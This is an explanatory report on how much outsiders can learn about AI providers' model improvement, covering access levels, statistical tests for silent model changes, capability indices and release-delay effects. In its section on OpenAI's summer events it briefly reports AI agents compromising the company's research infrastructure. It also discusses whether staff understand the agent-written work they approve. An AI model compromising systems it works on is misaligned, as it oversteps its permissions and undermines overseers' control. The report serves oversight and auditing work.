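# What outsiders can learn about how an AI provider improves its models when weights, training data and internal records are withheld

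## What is an AI provider's improvement process, and how much of it can outsiders see?

An AI provider is a company that trains AI models and lets other people use them, usually over the internet. Two of the best known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Their main products are language models, which are programs that take in text (and often images or files) and produce text, code or actions on a computer. Providers release new versions every few months. A provider's improvement process is everything it does to turn one version into the next. This covers the data, the training runs, the signals that mark some answers as better than others, the choice among candidate versions, and the people and AI agents who do the work. An agent here is a model that carries out a task over many steps, running code and using tools.

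Most people outside the company see only the results of this process, when they type something into the product and read the response. The provider keeps the model on its own computers, along with the training data and the records of the model's development. How much outsiders can still learn depends on which part of the process they ask about.

### From one version to the next

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. In pretraining, the provider starts with weights that produce gibberish and feeds the model an enormous amount of text and code. The model predicts what comes next, and software compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to make that continuation more likely next time. After enough repetitions, the model can write grammatical prose, recall facts and produce working programs.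 Providers rarely publish which texts they used, in what proportions, or what they filtered out. AI models already do some of this filtering, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop with participants from AI companies, government and universities. Outsiders see nothing at this stage because there is no product yet.

The provider next uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug or answering a question, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a program that checks whether the code runs, a human rater, or another AI model. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call the scores a reward signal, and the task, tools and grader together an environment. One company employee told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate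 around a thousand new environments, far more than he could have built alone.

The model's training inputs are the text, code, tasks, human ratings and reward signals used in these two stages. Providers normally keep these private, along with the execution details: the settings, code, logs, intermediate versions, amount of computing used, and who or what made each decision. Outsiders can do little more than look for traces of all this in the finished model's behavior.

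Researchers try many changes, test them, and keep a few. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's account of how its own researchers use AI, lists the steps: design an improvement, write tests for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and finally "integrate winning ideas into a core training run". The company does not disclose how it chooses the winning ideas or how many it rejects. The number rejected matters because a score that is the best of fifty attempts deserves less trust than the same score from a first attempt.

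A provider's staff often use a new model for weeks or months before anyone else does, partly to build the next one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as examples, and points out that some well-known safety incidents of 2026 involved models that the public could not yet use. Outsiders mostly find out about internal use afterwards. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI's chart of daily AI spending per researcher climbed steeply in late July, and guessed that employees had just received the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The guess is reasonable, but he could make it only because OpenAI had published the chart.

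The gap between internal and public models may widen. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 of them expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the models best at coding and research for themselves. These forecasts come from the minority of 182 invited people who agreed to an interview, and several of them thought the need for revenue would push companies to release such models.

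Once a model is released, outsiders can send it inputs, and the provider usually publishes a system card, a document describing the model and its test results. But the released model may not be the one in which the improvement happened. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to train a large base model, keep it private, and sell cheaper models distilled from it (trained on its outputs). Outsiders would then be unable to query the base model, where the improvement happened.

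Changes also continue after release. The system that answers a user's request, which this report calls the served model, includes the weights, hidden instructions placed ahead of the user's text, filters on inputs and outputs, routing that may send some requests to a different model, and the software that runs it all. A provider can alter any of these and keep the product's name.

Anthropic's system card for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which Willison quoted in June 2026, gives an unusually frank example of a change hidden from users. Anthropic had added safeguards that made Fable 5 less effective at helping people build rival frontier models. It planned to implement them by modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or fine-tuning a small number of parameters, and it wrote that they "will not be visible to the user". It estimated that they would affect about 0.03%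 of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Researchers objected loudly, and Anthropic withdrew the policy. The researchers were reacting to a passage in a 319-page document. Without that disclosure, affected users would have had to notice slightly worse help with a narrow kind of work and then rule out ordinary error.

Competition explains much of the secrecy. The evaluation group METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Toner and colleagues add that companies often have little incentive to collect the information and some incentive to publish whatever supports a story that investors like.

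### Three kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies the kinds of access an outside examiner can have to a system. Its terms are useful because they separate things that people tend to lump together as "transparency".

Black-box access lets someone design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. Ordinary customers and most outside researchers have this access. Testing a model this way is called behavioural evaluation.

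With white-box access, the examiner can read the model's weights and its activations (the numbers that pass through the model while it works on an input). They can also compute gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would change the output, and fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, to see what behaviour emerges. Grey-box access covers the many arrangements in between, such as seeing the probability the model gives to each possible next word.

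Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, including the method, source code, documentation, training data, deployment details, internal test results, logs and conversations with staff. The amount varies widely, from a short published summary of the model to a complete set of training records.

An examiner with white-box access has a full copy of the weights, the end product of the improvement process, but may still not know what data went in, which alternatives the company rejected, or who approved the result. That information falls under outside-the-box access, which white-box access does not include. In their comparison of techniques, Casper and colleagues therefore mark evaluations of data and methodology as impossible with the weights alone.

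Black-box access also makes it hard to tell what changed in a system, because users see only the combined behavior of the model and any filters around it. If a model that used to answer a certain question begins to refuse it, the provider may have retrained the weights or put a new filter in front of the old ones. The user sees a refusal either way. Casper and colleagues conclude that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit, but an outsider may want something less than an audit.

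### Four questions an outsider may ask

There are at least four things a person might want to know about the process behind the answers:

1. Has the model changed?
2. How fast is it improving?
3. What caused the improvement?
4. Is the process under control?

They get harder going down the list. An outsider can find out whether a model has changed by sending it the same inputs on two dates and comparing the outputs. Measuring the speed of improvement also takes only inputs and outputs, plus a measure that means the same thing on both dates, which is harder to get than it sounds.

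To explain a model's outputs, outsiders have to infer what happened inside the company, and several different events might have produced the same outputs. A cause is identifiable if the available observations can single it out. If two causes would produce the same observations, neither is identifiable, no matter how many prompts outsiders send.

A provider controls its improvement process if someone there knows what is changing the model, can roughly predict the effect, can stop or reverse the change, and can keep out unauthorised influences. Much of this depends on what people understand and what they could do in an emergency. A company that has never needed to reverse a training run may not know whether it could.

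An imaginary provider illustrates the differences. In spring it releases version 1, which gets 60% of the questions right on a public benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. In autumn it releases version 2, which gets 70%. The benchmark has a thousand questions, so the standard error of the difference is only about two percentage points, and luck is unlikely to explain the gain. The served model has changed, and it has improved by ten percentage points on this benchmark in six months.

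A higher benchmark score doesn't show outsiders why the model did better. The provider may have gathered better text for pretraining or built more reinforcement-learning environments. It may have trained forty candidates and released the one that scored highest on this benchmark. The questions may have leaked into the training data. The provider may even have kept the old weights and improved the hidden instruction it gives the model, or allowed more time to reason before answering. Or AI agents may have rewritten half the training code without anyone on the staff reading all the changes.

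A rise from 60 to 70 is consistent with all of these stories, so the score alone can't show which is true. The difference may not matter to someone choosing a chatbot, but it should matter a great deal to someone asking about control, because the provider in the last story has a problem that a provider who bought better data does not.

### How much of the work AI systems now do

The story about agents rewriting the code shows why the question of control has become more pressing. When people wrote every line and ran every experiment, outsiders could reasonably assume that someone at the company knew roughly what had gone into each version. AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, weakens that assumption. Toner and colleagues expected it to leave fewer results in a form that people can follow, and less time to review them, while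 competition pushed companies to move fast. Two companies have since published figures on how far this tendency has gone.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, divides the work into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting them). As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged what counted as success.

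The evidence is thinner for research. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path, and asked various models what to do next. Its best model of November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. But the company had picked moments when the researcher's choice was weak. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

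Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, which the company also thought somewhat high. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company wrote in its August Risk Report that AI had made research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace. Of the three estimates, the last seems the best guide to the pace of progress, since it covers the research as a whole and not just lines of code or individual output.

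Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives newer figures that come closer to measuring who does the work. It rates tasks on an automation scale from the research group Epoch AI, which had divided AI research and development into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Bodkin and colleagues report that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and is at least a collaborator on over 90% of it. The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) adds in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the 26% figure had been under 1% in February, and that Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. According to IT Home, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude models then researched how staff carried them out and assigned the ratings. Modest grading errors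 would not erase such a steep rise, but Claude models were again rating Claude's own contribution.

OpenAI instead reports how long its agents run. By mid-August 2026, it says, its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Running time doesn't measure results, because an agent can run for hours without making progress. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents produced, and people still set the priorities and decided what to scale up, pause or deploy.

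At both companies, people mostly choose the direction and agents do a large and growing part of the rest. It is less clear whether those people understand what they approve. On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads a task when it does most of it "end to end from a high-level ask" while a human supervises, corrects course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can do all that without understanding the result. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck, and quotes an employee as saying that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Bodkin and colleagues also note that neither company has named a level of automation at which it would stop.

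Outsiders know all this because the companies chose to publish it. The 26% figure does not appear in any benchmark score, and a customer who tested Claude every day from February to August could have seen it improve without learning who or what was improving it. Anthropic says public benchmarks "can't reveal" how much AI is speeding up AI development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of existing data, which consist mainly of such benchmarks.

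Events at OpenAI that summer bear more directly on control. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. On August 7 it restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing that researchers gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved most of that computing to other models, and the total across the training work that OpenAI analysed hardly changed. OpenAI published this account on September 6. Before then, users could not have worked out from ChatGPT's answers that the training had stopped, why it had stopped, or where the computing went.

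## Can users tell that the model behind a service has changed?

A change to the served model should usually affect a chatbot's answers, although a pause in training does not. Asking the same question on two dates and comparing the answers doesn't work as a test, because a language model rarely gives the same long answer twice. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random. Turning down the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is, to zero doesn't fully solve the problem, because differences in hardware and server load also slightly change the probabilities. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to commercial services with the random draw switched off, and ran the same models on their own machines. The outputs never matched exactly.

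An outsider has to find out whether two sets of answers differ by more than the model's ordinary variation. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. The tester collects answers to the same prompts at two times, or from two services, and measures how far apart the two sets are. The tester then works out what differences chance would produce if both sets came from the same distribution. If the observed difference is larger than 95% of those, the tester declares a change. Such a test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Its power is the chance that it detects a real change.

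### How many questions it takes

The simplest number to compare is accuracy. Suppose a service gets 84% of some kind of question right in March and 80% in June, and a customer wants an 80% chance of noticing. The number of questions needed in each period is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. This gives 7.84 × (0.1344 + 0.16) / 0.0016, or about 1,440 questions in March and another 1,440 in June. A customer who tried 100 questions each time would notice the drop only about 11% of the time. To catch a drop half as large, from 84% to 82%, the customer would need about 5,500. Asking identical questions on both dates brings these numbers down somewhat, because the difficulty of the questions then cancels out.

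Many changes move accuracy much less than this. To save memory, companies often quantise a model, storing each weight with fewer digits. Cai and colleagues measured Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, at 78.17% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and a quantised version at 77.84%. By the formula above, telling the two apart would take about 250,000 questions for each version, but MMLU has only 14,042. Accuracy records only whether each answer was right, so researchers have looked for tests that use the rest of the text.

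### Checking a service against published weights

Some developers, including Meta, publish their models' weights, and dozens of companies sell access to these open-weight models. Customers mostly connect through an API, which lets their own programs send requests and receive answers. They can't see whether the company is running the full model or a cheaper one. But anyone with enough hardware can run the published weights and compare the answers with those from the company's service.

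Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a formal test. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages, and collected about ten answers per prompt from the service and ten from the reference. They then took pairs of answers to the same prompt and counted the positions at which both had the same token. Two answers from one model should resemble each other about as much as an answer from the service resembles one from the reference. The test measures any gap with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

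MMD = (average similarity within the service's answers) + (average similarity within the reference answers) − 2 × (average similarity across the two)

If both sets come from the same source, this statistic is close to zero. To see how much it varies from zero by chance, the tester can pool the two sets, then repeatedly split the pool at random and recompute the statistic.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It nearly always detected a swap for a different model, except within the Llama family, where it caught about three in four. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 endpoints (each endpoint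 is one model served by one company), at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had released, some by more than an entirely different model would have.

A company that wanted to cheat could watch for the same prompt being sent ten times. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that is harder to spot. They send the service 100 ordinary-looking prompts, once each, and have the reference model answer each prompt 100 times. They score every answer by how unlikely its tokens are under the reference model, based on where each token ranks among that model's predictions. For each prompt, they then calculate the percentile of the service's score among the 100 reference scores. These percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100 if the service runs the reference model, but they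 bunch up if it runs a different one.

Zhu and colleagues report power averaged over shares of substituted answers from 0% to 100%. For models quantised to 4 bits per weight, this average ranged from 0.39 to 0.64. For the 8-bit versions of Google's Gemma and Mistral's model, it was 0.05, no better than flagging services at random one time in twenty. The MMD test did about as badly on those two models.

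The MMD test can also mislead. One service running the Mistral model failed it every time because a space was missing at the start of each answer, which shifted every character out of position. With the space restored, the test flagged the service 21% of the time.

### Mixing, and recognising the test

A company can also send some requests to the real model and the rest to a cheaper one. This makes the MMD test much weaker because the discrepancy it measures shrinks with the square of the substituted share. If a fifth of the answers come from the substitute, the signal is a twenty-fifth as large as with full substitution. When Cai and colleagues had an 8-bit version supply 20% of the answers, the test did no better than chance. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when the 8-bit version supplied all the answers, which is much worse than Gao and colleagues' median would suggest.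 Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell a quantised model's writing from the original's, but these were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

Honest companies also make substitution harder to detect. They choose their own temperature, penalise repetition and add hidden instructions, mostly without telling anyone, and each choice changes the text. An auditor has to allow for these changes before accusing a company of substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measured how much this allowance weakens detection. With thresholds wide enough to avoid flagging honest companies' settings, adapted versions of both the MMD test and the rank-based test had zero power against 10% substitution at 200 requests.

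TokenRhythm's method relies on the fact that an honest temperature setting shifts all the answers a little, while a substitute model produces a few very odd ones. It first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that still look highly unlikely. With 200 requests per audit, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits of any of 26 ordinary honest endpoints. These results come from a company testing its own product. In one test setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, and the method missed it every time, even with 400 requests.

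Finally, a provider can compare incoming prompts with known benchmarks and send any match to the genuine model, which defeats every method that relies on a fixed list of questions. *AgentProv* (2026), which tests services by how their models use tools, reports that it can't catch a provider on a query the provider recognises and answers by replaying the right model's behaviour. On queries the provider hasn't seen before, it has to use the substitute, which the method detects. *CertClaim* (2026) audits services for coding agents, and its tests include providers who know the method. When a provider sent half its traffic to a cheaper model, one batch of tasks exposed between 88% and 100% of cases, and four batches exposed all of them. When a quarter of the traffic went to the cheaper model, four batches exposed at least 87%. Providers can still cheat these newer tests, but they have to serve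 the real model often enough to lose much of the saving from using a cheaper one.

### When the weights are secret

Most of these methods need a trusted copy of the model. For Claude, ChatGPT and other closed models, outsiders don't have one.

Someone buying a closed model through a reseller can compare the reseller's answers with those of the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did so with the MMD test and found that one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers statistically different from OpenAI's own. *KBF* (2026) uses obscure factual questions that the official model answers consistently. In simulations, it caught 95% of resellers that swapped in another model for 15% of requests. Outsiders can compare the official service only with its own past answers. This can show that the service has changed since an earlier date, but not whether it was running the advertised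 model on that date.

Providers help somewhat by selling dated versions of their models. A customer can ask for gpt-4o, an alias that OpenAI may point at newer models, or for gpt-4o-2024-11-20, which is supposed to stay the same. Choosing the dated version is called pinning. Someone who runs tests through an alias may be comparing two different models without knowing it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 through an alias twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

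In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked what nine providers disclose about model versions. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, and five documented names that customers can pin. Only two published a full list showing which dated version each alias currently pointed to. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat from May 2024 onward while using it for several successive models. No provider published anything that would let an outsider confirm that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety documents, so even customers who pin a name have to trust the provider.

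A provider that keeps its promise not to change the weights may still change the software around them. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tracked a model under the most specific name its provider offered. Over time, one component of the bias it measured halved while a closely related one held steady, a change that a single overall score could have hidden. The paper concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because no setting lets the customer freeze the software that serves the model.

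Users can now monitor a service for changes in several ways without access to its weights. The most sensitive method requires grey-box access because it uses the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which some APIs return. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token back, and record the probabilities of that token and the other most likely candidates. They do this every hour and compare one day's averages with the next day's. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1, a year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents.

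Researchers followed 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, all but three of them in open-weight models. They found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. This is only modest evidence that OpenAI's versions didn't change during those months, because the researchers set a very high threshold for declaring a change and could have missed smaller ones. They wrote to several providers about the suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

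The method depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned probabilities. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic among the companies that did not provide them. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which makes one-token checks there impossible.

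*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, describes a test that needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. At a very low temperature, these prompts are highly sensitive to small changes in the model, because the software divides each token's score by the temperature before drawing a token, which magnifies tiny differences in score. At a temperature of 0.001, for example, two tokens with tied scores each come up half the time. If a small change to the weights pushes one score ahead by just 0.01, that token comes up more than 99.99% of the time. Prompts with a clear favourite don't reveal such a change, because the model gives the same token before and after it.

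The researchers found such prompts by trying thousands of very short inputs three times each and keeping those that gave different answers. They found at least one on about three quarters of the 131 endpoints they tried. Five prompts, with three answers each, are enough for a daily check. In an earlier 23-day run, they monitored 53 endpoints and saw eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one. The researchers mostly picked cheap endpoints, though, so these results are weak evidence of how often the leading closed models change.

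In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) use a heavier method that sends 800 short requests every few hours. On their own test server, it detected a new model, a quantised model and new serving software at the first check after the switch, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. They then monitored several companies serving Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot's own endpoint never changed, while another company's changed at nearly every check, which makes it hard to say what would count as a change in that service.

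A third company, Parasail, triggered an alarm in December 2025. Its staff said a machine had physically failed and they had moved to a different hardware supplier. The test had detected a real change, but an outsider who took the alarm to mean a new model would have been wrong.

### Why a detected change doesn't reveal its cause

None of these tests can distinguish new weights from new instructions, different hardware or a bug, and people can easily misjudge even what kind of change took place.

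The best-known example is from 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* and found large differences on several tasks. GPT-4 seemed to have become much worse at saying whether a number is prime. Many users had been complaining that ChatGPT was getting worse, and the results appeared to prove them right. Random variation doesn't explain the differences, since according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the same version gave a different answer only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again.

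The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that every number in the test was prime. On such a test, a program that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores zero, though neither can tell primes from other numbers. They argued that GPT-4 had done roughly this, switching from "prime" to "not prime" as its usual answer, and that it had not been good at the task in March either. Half the test numbers should have been composite, in which case both versions would have scored near 50%.

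The study's result on computer code has also been misinterpreted. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites it as showing that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% "without any version change". But Chauvin and colleagues point out that the two versions were openly different, so this was not a silent update. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, and the study counted such code as not running. In both cases the test correctly detected a change in behaviour, which was then mistaken for a loss of ability. Still, the formatting change was a real problem for any user whose software it broke.

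In 2025, users of Claude noticed a loss of quality but couldn't work out the cause. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes it to three separate bugs in the systems that serve the model. On August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8%, began going to servers set up for much longer documents. A routine change in how the company spread its traffic on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. On August 25, a faulty configuration on one type of chip started putting occasional Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. An update the same day exposed a bug in a compiler (software that translates code into machine instructions) that sometimes made the system drop the most probable next token.

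About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, got at least one answer from the wrong kind of server. Others saw nothing wrong. Once a request went to a faulty server, the user's follow-ups were likely to go there too, so two people comparing notes could honestly disagree. Many users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately lowering quality at busy times. Anthropic denied this, and its account of the bugs is detailed enough to be convincing, but users could not have determined the cause from the answers alone.

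Anthropic had trouble finding the bugs too. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on what else was running, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. An outside tester would have had to catch a fault that affected 16% of one model's requests at its worst, and under 1% for most of August. Many of the tests above fail at those rates, though a broken server may be easier to spot than a quantised model.

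Something similar happened in 2026. In March, users began to complain that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits made the program look frozen. It announced this inside the product, and reversed it on April 7.
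- On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. Claude became forgetful and repeated itself. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short, and withdrew it four days later after one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

The third change had passed several weeks of internal testing. If the drop was from 84% to 81% accuracy, a tester would need to ask about 2,500 questions before the change and another 2,500 after it to have a good chance of detecting the drop.

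Because each change reached different users at different times, the overall effect again looked like a vague, general decline. Users were right that something had got worse, but Anthropic reports that the API, which nearly all the monitoring methods rely on, was unaffected throughout. A researcher tracking the API that spring would have seen no decline and might well have wrongly dismissed the complaints.

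## How fast is a provider improving, and can outsiders tell why?

Detecting a change in a model doesn't show whether the model got better, or how quickly. A single benchmark rarely measures progress for long, because the best models eventually get nearly everything right. Leading benchmarks often reach that point within two years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers then checked and revised. The problem is most pressing for the skills that matter in building AI. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these skills are getting harder to measure.

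### Many tests on one scale

Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which borrows a method from school exams. Two pupils who sat different exams can still be compared if enough other pupils sat both, because those pupils' results show which exam was harder. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the same method for models. When several models have taken the same two benchmarks, their scores show how the benchmarks compare in difficulty. These overlaps connect old and new benchmarks on a single scale.

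The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an index score of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model with an index score of 150 should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

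Epoch's software uses the benchmark results to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The software uses no information about release dates, companies or computing power, so the scores don't depend on any assumption about what causes progress.

The formula also shows why percentage points are a poor measure of how fast a provider is improving. The imaginary provider from earlier raised its score from 60% to 70%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, that gain takes 2.1 index points, or about eight weeks of progress at the pace of today's leading models. On one with WeirdML's slope, it takes 5.5 points, or almost five months at the same pace.

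Epoch AI calculates that pace as 14 points a year, based on the 13 models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. The record rose from 136.6 to 162.5 over that period, which began when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Earlier models without this kind of reasoning had improved by about 6 points a year.

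Epoch also extended the line to November 12, 2026, predicting a record of 168.0 with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174.1. If the pace holds steady, the chance of a record above that range is only about one in twenty. Such a record would be some evidence that progress had sped up, though a single model couldn't establish it.

Anyone can use the same table to estimate one company's rate of improvement. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025 and its GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 a year later, a gain of 11.6 points. Both scores have error margins, and if the errors are independent, the real gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 15 points. That range is too wide to tell whether OpenAI kept up with the leaders' pace or fell behind it.

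There are other reasons not to rely on small differences in index scores. Epoch AI refits the index as results come in, which changes old scores. It first listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and now lists it at 153.1, a difference equal to more than three weeks of progress. Some benchmarks also contain mistakes. The first version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, had an error rate of 43% in its lower tiers, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* says the team rescales the scores to allow for this. Fourteen of the 59 benchmarks rely on scores that developers reported for their own models. Epoch AI also concedes that one number oversimplifies a model's ability. If a company made its model much better at law but no better at programming, the model's index score could barely change.

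### Release dates

Outsiders date a model by its launch, but the provider may have finished it long before. Suppose a provider's best internal model gains a steady 10 points a year. The provider launches one model a month after finishing it. Twelve months later it launches another, which it had finished four months before launch. It finished the two models nine months apart, so the newer one scores 7.5 points higher. An outsider who divides by the year between launches will wrongly conclude that progress has slowed by a quarter.

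In general,

apparent rate = true rate × (1 − increase in delay / time between launches)

If the delay had shrunk from four months to one, the same provider would have appeared to gain 12.5 points a year. A constant delay doesn't distort the estimate as long as progress is steady, although the public always sees an old model.

When a provider improves faster, the same delay before release hides more progress from outsiders. A four-month delay hides 3.3 points of progress at 10 points a year and 6.7 points at 20. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes this point in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* and expects the delays to grow too, because a public launch takes effort away from building the next model. A launch requires misuse filters, product design, legal work, arrangements with cloud companies, and extra training in skills the company doesn't need for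 its own research, such as making slides. These incentives are real, but Patel is predicting from them how companies will behave and has no measurements of the delay.

Something like this seems to have affected estimates for Anthropic in 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) acknowledges that someone plotting only the public models could argue that the pace was steady apart from one jump at Mythos. Adding unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times and made that argument hard to defend. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR used internal data and found Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. The data was often open to more than one interpretation.

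Even the size of the jump at Mythos depends on who measures it. Outside estimates on Epoch's index put the model on the existing trend, as Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* But Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which outsiders can't rerun and which probably includes more benchmarks, many of them internal.

### The luckiest of 27

A provider can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Suppose it tests 27 equally good variants, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The luckiest variant will score about 20 points too high on average. The bias grows quickly at first and then slowly, from about 6 points with two variants to 15 with ten and 22 with fifty.

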